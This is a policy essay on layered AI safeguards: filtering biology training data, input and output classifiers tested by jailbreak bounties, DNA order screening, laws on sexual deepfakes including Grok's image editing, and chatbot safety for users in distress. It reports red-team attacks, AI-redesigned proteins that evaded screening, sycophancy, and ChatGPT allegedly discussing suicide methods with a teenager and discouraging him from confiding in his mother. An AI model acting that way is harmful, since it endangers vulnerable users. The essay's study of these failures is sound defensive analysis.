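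Filtering a fact out of the training data also doesn't stop a model from using it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and showed the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. An AI agent with a search tool could look up the missing information itself.

The researchers reply that a person with the search tool could find the same text without the model, so the model would add little. This is partly convincing, but a novice who can find a paper may not understand it, and might value a model that explains it. Circuit breaking did better on the open-book test because it disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content, including content in the prompt. The two methods cover some of each other's weaknesses, but none of the combinations withstood an attack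 that used both further training and supplied documents.

Filtering's success with biology does not extend to every harm. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with attempts to filter out toxic language, which did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, and much less well for attitudes and habits that a model can learn from almost any text. If so, filtering would do little against phishing, which requires only the knowledge found in ordinary office email.

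### Classifiers around the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's method starts from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. In their chemical example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not helping someone buy restricted chemicals.

The researchers ask a language model to write questions and answers in every category. They translate and rephrase these examples, add known jailbreak techniques, and train two classifiers on the result. One classifier reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and stops the answer if the estimated risk becomes too high. If a new threat appears, the company can rewrite the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the original model.

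Sharma and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a field rather than a single forbidden answer, because a novice would need one. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's, though some attackers did extract harmful information.

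The testing also exposed an ordinary software error that examining the classifier alone would not have revealed. The error let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without classifiers.

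*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) changes the design in two ways. First, the new classifier reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless by itself. Second, because reading all traffic this closely takes a lot of compute, the system screens it with a probe, a simple calculation on the signals that the language model already produces internally while it writes. The probe takes almost no extra compute and can be oversensitive because it does not refuse anything. It sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the more accurate classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

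Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests and used about one-fortieth as much computation as a version that read everything closely. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness but no way to get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers using automated tools and substantial effort did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

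The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the improvement in refusals look larger than it was, because the two figures come from different versions, traffic and lists of restricted content. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of requests, or 730 in a million, compared with 500 for the new system. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer. The bigger gain was in cost, since a company has less reason to switch off a cheap safeguard.

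A rate of 0.05% is far below the 1% in the phishing example, but it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. The rate could be much higher for a virologist. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The classifier cannot determine from the conversation whether the user works in a licensed laboratory, so a provider that wanted to serve such users would need the kind of identity checks Wybitul proposed for dual-use requests.

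These measures don't constrain someone who runs downloaded weights, because the classifiers are separate programs that the user can leave out. For an open-weight model, protection has to come from training, as with data filtering, or from obstacles elsewhere. This weakness matters more because open-weight models tend to follow the best closed ones within months.

### Checking who orders which DNA

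Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs custom DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers check these orders. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

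This works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none. It also gives the supplier information that a chatbot provider usually lacks, such as a delivery address and an institution that can confirm the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls synthesis companies one of the few chokepoints between knowledge on a computer and biological capability.

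Screening by comparison is limited because a database contains only sequences already recognised as dangerous. AI tools can change a protein's sequence substantially while possibly preserving its function. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned this way could evade the screening software that suppliers use. They worked only on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

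According to Hindustan Times, screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. They didn't have to retrain a language model or recall anything from its users. But the fixes protect customers only where suppliers install them, and further advances in protein design may require more fixes. The newspaper points out that somebody has to pay for that work.

The other weakness is uneven participation. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary. Gammack calls the arrangement largely "an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that screens may lose orders to a competitor that doesn't.

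In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) define success by 2030 as more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, some suppliers would not screen, and an attacker needs only one of them. They therefore want policies and public statements to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. They also want legitimate customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Monrad and colleagues write for Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues.

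### The law in late 2026

American policy on screening grew out of voluntary practice and still relies mostly on conditions attached to research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the first version of the framework, from April 2024, which required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

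The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes the new policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), using a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

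The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Except during limited offline use, a new machine must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The government will finish phasing in the policy in October 2027.

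The policy's main advance on the honor system is that screening is verified. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting in *Science*, quotes several American specialists who welcome the policy but find it incomplete. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects misuse to become harder but finds some of the wording too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about machines already in use and about ways of making pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

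The policy does not cover private laboratories and companies without federal funding. Suppliers that serve both funded and unfunded customers may choose to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A future administration could also revise the policy, because Congress has not passed it as a law.

Two bills would go further. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill, H.R. 10197, as introduced on 31 August and in committee. Both bills were still pending when NTI wrote on 12 November. NTI wants Congress to combine them and to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines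 that sells to American or foreign customers.

The bills have unusual support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents a June 2026 open letter calling for a legal duty to screen. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. As ChinaTalk observes, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers rather than model developers, so these signatories would give up little. But leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too. Their companies would bear the costs of screening, though a law would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

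A national law requiring DNA synthesis screening would not cover foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34% and argues that a customer could send an order to a country with looser rules. It also describes Chinese AI companies as more inclined to publish their models' weights. System-level safeguards are less effective when weights are public, so screening is more valuable in China.

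Other governments have also started work on screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in January that the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for small companies that sell only in their own country.

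Screening also does nothing once someone has released a biological agent. Gronvall regards it as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparation and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. These measures require no information about the attacker.

### What each operator had to know

O'Brien and colleagues needed expert knowledge of which subjects are dangerous before training began, but they did not need to know who would use the model. Because their filter does not distinguish between users, a vaccine researcher who runs the filtered model loses the same knowledge as a would-be attacker. A provider that keeps the weights closed could restore some of that knowledge by giving trusted users access to a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but it would then have to know who those users are.

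Anthropic had to know what a dangerous conversation looks like, including how attackers disguise it, and keep learning as the disguises changed. It didn't need to know who the user was, because a detailed request for help with a weapon is alarming whoever sends it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the model lacks context therefore applies less to such a request than to a polite email with a link. The objection is stronger for legitimate research on dangerous pathogens, where a scientist and an attacker may ask the same question. In those cases, the provider has to verify who is asking or accept that it will sometimes refuse the scientist.

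A DNA supplier has to know what a sequence might do and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. It can ask an institution about the customer, but a sequence's function is becoming harder to determine as AI tools produce designs that resemble nothing in the databases. Small suppliers are unlikely to keep up with this research alone. Under the new American policy, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening services against it. The policy makes these duties subject to available funding, which Endy doubts is certain.

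## Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) traces the popularity of sexual deepfakes to 2017 and reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. The simplest are "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image of them.

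Laws and company policies often group child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images, with intimate images of adults who did not consent to them. The two need partly different safeguards, because a model can often recognise a request for child sexual abuse material from the request alone, but can't tell from a request whether an adult has consented.

### What the request reveals

A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever anyone does with it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor call such content "intrinsically problematic" and want developers to train models to refuse to generate it. The model can refuse without information about who is asking or why. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to request it, apart from a few police investigators and people who test safeguards.

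The same intimate image of an adult can be abusive or consensual, and nothing in the image shows which. Narayanan and Kapoor overlooked this when they first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule. In a footnote correcting this, they now consider these images an excellent illustration of the rule, since a model can refuse to make them only by refusing all intimate images, just as it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing all emails.

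They still think that refusing all nudes is a reasonable tradeoff and refusing all emails is not, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Suppose a share *q* of requests is abusive, fulfilling an abusive request does harm *H*, and refusing an innocent one does harm *C*. Refusing everything is worthwhile if *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently if *H*/*C* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*.

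In the phishing example, one email request in 10,000 was malicious, so refusing is worthwhile only if a phishing email does more than 9,999 times as much harm as refusing an honest request. If one request in 100 for a nude image involves someone who did not consent, the threshold falls to 99 times. Both shares are invented. But *C*, the harm of refusing an honest request, is also smaller for nudes, since most people can do without an AI-made nude more easily than without help with their email. The harm to a victim can also last for years. For sexual images of children, the share of harmful requests, *q*, is close to one, so refusal is worthwhile at almost any ratio of harms.

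The trade does have drawbacks for artists, adult performers and people who want pictures of themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that developers who have already accepted the trade "can try to enforce it at the model level", at least for closed models.

Even intrinsic harm can be hard to recognise. A model has to judge whether the person in a photograph is a child, and a 17-year-old may look like an adult. If the model refuses to sexualise photographs of any real person, it does not have to guess, so a rule adopted to protect adults also protects teenagers.

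### Starting from the harm

Many risk assessments start with a model. The analyst asks what it can do, imagines how that could hurt someone and looks for a way to change the model or its outputs. Another method starts with the harm. The analyst maps the people, organisations and technology that contribute to the harm, then looks for every point where someone could reduce it. This method is close to Dobbe's system safety, and under it the model is one of several places to intervene.

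The analyst also has to decide who should act at each point. That depends on who has the relevant expertise, who has the practical means, who is independent of the company and who represents the people affected. One organisation rarely meets all four criteria, so the analyst usually divides the work among several.

The method separates three harms involving intimate images. A training dataset may contain real intimate images, which violates the privacy of the people shown even if the model never reproduces the images. A model may generate a new sexual image of an identifiable person. People may also circulate intimate images, real or synthetic.

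Who should do what depends on whether the problem is images in the training data, a model producing new ones, or images already circulating. The maker of a dataset is better placed to remove these images than the developer of each model, because one clean-up covers every model trained on the data. Developers can stop a model from producing new images, but organisations that work with victims know more about what counts as abuse. Once an image is circulating, the platform can delete it, but the person depicted knows whether she consented. The table applies this reasoning to the main measures.

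| Measure | Level | Fact it depends on | Who has the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing images from training data | Model | What the pictures show | Dataset maker, with help from victims' groups |
| Trained refusal | Model | What the user is asking for | Provider |
| Output filter | System | What the finished picture shows | Provider |
| Limits on uploaded photographs | System | That the photograph shows a real person | Provider |
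| Shared database of known images | Context | That someone has already reported the image | Victims and child-protection groups |
| Removal from a platform | Context | That the person did not consent | Victim |
| Payment and app-store bans | Context | What the product is for | Payment company or app store |
| Criminal law | Context | Who made or published the image, and what they knew | Investigators and the victim |

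A map like this shows where someone could act but not how much good it would do, which depends on how each measure fails.

### How the measures fail

In 2024 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from companies at several of these points. AI developers promised to source their datasets responsibly, to remove nude images from the training data of certain models and to test whether their models produce abusive images. Payment companies promised to help limit payments to businesses that produce or publish such images. GitHub, which hosts software, promised to ban tools designed for making them.

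Removing only the abusive images from training data may leave a model able to generate them, because image models can combine things they learned from different pictures. Removing all nudity is more thorough, but it probably protects open-weight models less well than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of biology texts, because nude photographs for retraining a model are easier to collect than dangerous biology texts.

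An output filter can catch an image that the model's refusal training failed to block, because it examines the image instead of the wording of the request. Limits on uploads use an even clearer signal. When a user uploads a photograph of someone and asks the system to remove the clothes, the purpose is clear, and the main thing the system doesn't know is whether the person consented. The account's history may help with that, because a user who uploads photographs of 20 different women is evidently editing pictures of other people. None of these measures works on software that people run on their own computers.

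Platforms use shared databases to detect known images. An organisation computes a short code, called a hash, from each known image, and platforms compare the hashes of new uploads with the list. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs such a service for images of child abuse, and StopNCII runs one for intimate images of adults. The platform doesn't have to judge whether an adult consented, because the victim has already reported the image. But a new AI-generated image matches nothing until someone finds and reports it. DNA screening has the same weakness when a redesigned protein resembles nothing in the database.

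Payment companies and app stores need to know only what a product is for. This is easy to tell for an app that advertises undressing people, but harder for a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. Removing a popular chatbot from an app store would affect millions of people who never asked it for nude images.

### Grok's image editing, January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. Around the start of 2026, users found that it would edit photographs of real people when given short instructions such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". LexisNexis attributes this to a feature called "Spicy Mode". Profit's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) describes hyper-realistic pictures of women in microscopic bikinis.

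Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and that some such images showed children. Entrevue puts the total in the millions, which is plausible, since 5,000 images an hour would reach a million in just over eight days. However, Entrevue calls the images sexually explicit, and a count that includes bikini pictures would cover more than explicit images.

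On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This system-level change probably reduced the number of images, and subscribers are easier to trace because they have given payment details. But it did not distinguish acceptable edits from abusive ones, and nothing in the announcement indicated that subscribers could no longer edit photos of strangers to undress them.

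The more important change came on 14 January, when the company said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. According to TechSpot (2026), only subscribers could continue to create and edit images through the Grok account on X. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) adds that xAI would block some image generation by location, depending on local law.

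xAI did not explain how the block worked. But a restriction on one account, combined with others that vary by subscription or country, belongs to the system, and none of these announcements mentioned retraining the model. Nor did xAI try to find out who had consented. It refused a whole category of edits, accepting the trade that Narayanan and Kapoor had described, though for revealing clothes as well as nudity. Some people who wanted to see themselves in swimwear lost a feature.

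xAI had ample context in this episode. The instructions were explicit, the photographs often showed real people, and the same business ran the chatbot and the network on which the pictures appeared. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, referred to material that xAI had "produced and posted online". In most deepfake cases, one company's tool makes the picture and another company's platform spreads it, so neither sees the whole sequence. Here, a block on editing prevented both the creation and the spread of the pictures.

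Governments reacted within days. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026) reports that British ministers had warned X of heavy fines or a block on the whole service. Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January. According to *Market News* (2026), he also sent a letter demanding that xAI stop generating and distributing the images, and Grok faced access blocks abroad. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission would assess whether xAI's changes protected people in the EU. The timing suggests that xAI, which already had the technical means to block the edits, acted because of outside pressure.

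### Removal after publication: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States already had a federal law on such images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). This part applied immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a way of removing images (Free Speech Coalition, *Reminder*, 2026), so the removal duty was still four months away during the Grok controversy.

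Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people report intimate images of themselves. A platform must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content, so an app that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it may not be covered.

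The Act intervenes in the deployment context and relies on the victim to supply a fact the model lacks, which is that the person shown did not consent. This also makes enforcement fairly simple. The law firm Reed Smith points out in *Covered platforms are you ready to Take It Down* that a single complaint can establish a breach if it shows that someone made a valid request and the image is still online. The regulator doesn't have to examine the platform's software or the model that made the image.

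All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19* (2026) reports that digital-rights groups are concerned about the law's effects on free expression, privacy and due process. A platform with 48 hours to act and a large penalty for leaving an image up has good reason to delete it before checking whether the request is mistaken or malicious.

The victim also has to discover the image before reporting it, and by then others may have saved it. An altered copy may not count as identical. The threat of prosecution may deter some people from publishing such images, but neither part of the Act requires the maker of an image tool to prevent the tool from producing them.

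### Prohibiting the tool: the European ban

The European Union has gone further and banned the tools. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to tackle the technology "instead of reprimanding platforms". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added a version in March 2026, and Parliament added its own.

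The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats adults and children differently. For adults, it covers only realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. For children, it applies regardless of consent and includes wholly synthetic material. The exception covers people with a lawful reason under national law, such as police investigators or testers checking that a system complies. Without it, a developer might be unable to test the safeguard that the law requires.

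A provider breaks the law if it offers a system intended to make the banned material. It also breaks the law if it offers a system for other purposes that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material, without taking reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The second rule matters most for a general chatbot like Grok. A person or business using a system breaks the law only if they use it for the purpose of making banned material, so accidental output doesn't count.

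The regulation lets providers choose where to intervene. Some of its example safeguards change the model (cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse requests), and others belong to the system (filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection). It also mentions procedures for acting on reports. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must account for foreseeable circumvention, but only if it needs no significant technical modification. The developer of an open-weight model therefore does not seem to be responsible merely because someone retrained it on nude photographs, but the person who retrained it could be.

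The regulation also requires a provider that sells a tool for making intimate images of real people to distribute it in a way that allows reliable collection and proof of consent. The provider could, for instance, require the person depicted to confirm through her own verified account. This would give the system information about consent that it otherwise lacks, much as Wybitul's identity checks would show a provider whether a user works in a laboratory. Consent to making a picture does not cover publishing it, so a platform may need to ask again.

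The ban may miss many of the pictures that prompted it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, links the ban to the outrage over Grok and mentions fake images of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. But the regulation does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so the smallest bikinis may be covered, but an ordinary one probably isn't. Victims may still have a claim under privacy or image rights laws. The narrow definition keeps clothes-fitting apps legal, and xAI's restriction on revealing clothing is broader than the ban in this respect.

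Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A grace period ended the same day for older generative systems, whose providers must now mark their output as AI-made in a machine-readable form. This mark may help a platform identify a fake, but it does little for the person in the picture. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, similarly said that neither labelling content nor removing it after the harm was enough, according to the Romanian article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

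Evidence on enforcement so far covers only the ban's first day. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed national authorities to enforce the AI Act, and another 11 countries had made only temporary appointments. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Entrevue that the ban should at least make large companies think harder about safeguards. A European fine is less of a threat to small websites run from outside the EU.

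The Commission therefore also turned to the companies through which people find these tools. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants regulators to watch payment services as well. A website outside the EU can ignore the Commission's letters, but it still needs visitors and usually a way to charge them.

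## Chatbots and users in mental distress

When a chatbot conversation worsens a person's distress, there is usually no attacker, unlike in phishing, biological weapons and sexual deepfakes, where someone uses AI to harm other people. The threat model is an ordinary or vulnerable user, a conversation that may go on for months, and a product whose maker gains when people keep using it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which they limited mostly to misuse, is less useful here because the user often isn't hiding anything.

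OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week. Many of them may have been in distress before they opened the app. The estimate indicates how many people at risk use the chatbot, but not how many it harms or helps.

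### How harm builds up

A simple way to test a chatbot is to send it a harmful question, record the answer and move on to the next question. Because this method tests each reply separately, it can miss the harm that a long conversation causes.

Part of the problem is that even a low rate of unsafe replies adds up over many messages. If 99.9% of a chatbot's replies to a distressed user are safe, someone who receives 300 replies in a day has a 26% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Over a week at that rate, the chance is 88%.

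This calculation assumes that the chatbot is as safe at the end of a conversation as at the beginning, which may not be true. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

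Harm can also build up over many replies, even if each would pass a test on its own. There is nothing wrong with one warm answer to a lonely person, but hundreds of them may leave that person less inclined to talk to anyone else. Models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. A chatbot that treats this as playful and explores the idea with curiosity could reinforce it.

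### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. On 26 August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI published its statement about long conversations the same day. In it, the company made a general admission about the product but conceded nothing about Adam's case.

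The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), by the family's lawyers, Jay Edelson and colleagues, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age, and by March he was using the product for nearly four hours a day. Yet no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

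They also allege that the moderation software gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. If so, the software scored the photograph without using the information the system already had about him.

Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that ChatGPT fails both tests, and they allege defects in both the model and the system. They say OpenAI instructed the model to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume users had good intentions and not ask them to clarify their intent. At the system level, they say ChatGPT could block requests for copyrighted text but did not cut off conversations about suicide.

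The complaint also criticises OpenAI's testing. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer these figures from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5. The later test may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

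OpenAI answered in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company argued Adam broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11 and that people he had turned to for help ignored him. Edelson replied that Adam had used the chatbot in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quotes his chats selectively.

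MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyers accept that it sometimes suggested help, but say it then continued the conversation. Both accounts could be accurate. A test that passed any reply containing a hotline number might pass many of the replies in dispute.

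"Misuse" is a legal defence here and means something different than in the phishing case. Carmakers have to plan for some foreseeable misuse even when the manual forbids it. OpenAI had been training its models since early 2023 to respond to people who say they want to hurt themselves, so it evidently expected such conversations.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge could take over. By July, a judge had begun planning the proceedings. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen lawsuits, that at least 50 were expected, and that the litigation could last years. Bernard and Hendrix (2026)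 reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers filed four more lawsuits in October and expect them to join the same proceeding.

### Retraining the model

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5 to better handle conversations in which users show signs of psychosis or mania, discuss suicide or self-harm, or rely on the chatbot emotionally. The company wrote guides describing good and bad replies, then trained and tested the model against them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the model's replies.

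OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, real use | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Desired replies, automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The columns are not directly comparable. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The improvement on suicide and self-harm in real use also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at about the same time, so retraining may not account for all of it.

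Each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations chosen because models were likely to fail them. A 91% score therefore means that the model usually follows OpenAI's guide in hard cases, not that 9% of ordinary replies are bad. Following the guide is only as useful as the guide itself, and OpenAI wrote it, trained the model on it and ran the tests. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check, but different clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

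OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. If this means that the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most about 67% before the update. The 2026 test must then have been much harder than the earlier one, and a model that scores above 95% on one set of long conversations can fail often on another.

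Fortune (2025) describes an independent study by RAND that found a need for "further refinement" in how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude handle questions about suicide.

### Controls around the model

The May 2026 update also changed the system. When a conversation raises a serious safety concern, a separate model can write a short factual note about it, and ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations for a limited time. This addresses risks that no single conversation reveals. In OpenAI's tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone who is not suicidal as if they were.

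Other controls act on how people use the product. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* describes them as gentle nudges, and users can ignore them. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* then announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Routing lets a company use its safest model for the conversations that most need it, but only if the system recognises them as sensitive.

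Under these measures, a company would limit the use of its own product. OpenAI argues that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that people who find it helpful will keep subscribing. However, The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition. Subscribers pay the same amount however long they chat, but those who are attached to the chatbot are less likely to cancel.

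After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. This is simpler than detecting which teenagers' conversations are becoming dangerous, but the company still has to identify which users are under 18, and those it excludes may move to another chatbot.

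OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. Its software uses signals including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is active. An adult mistaken for a teenager can confirm their age with a selfie. But knowing a user's age is only useful if the system acts on it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had already recorded that Adam was 16.

### What the company knows and what the family knows

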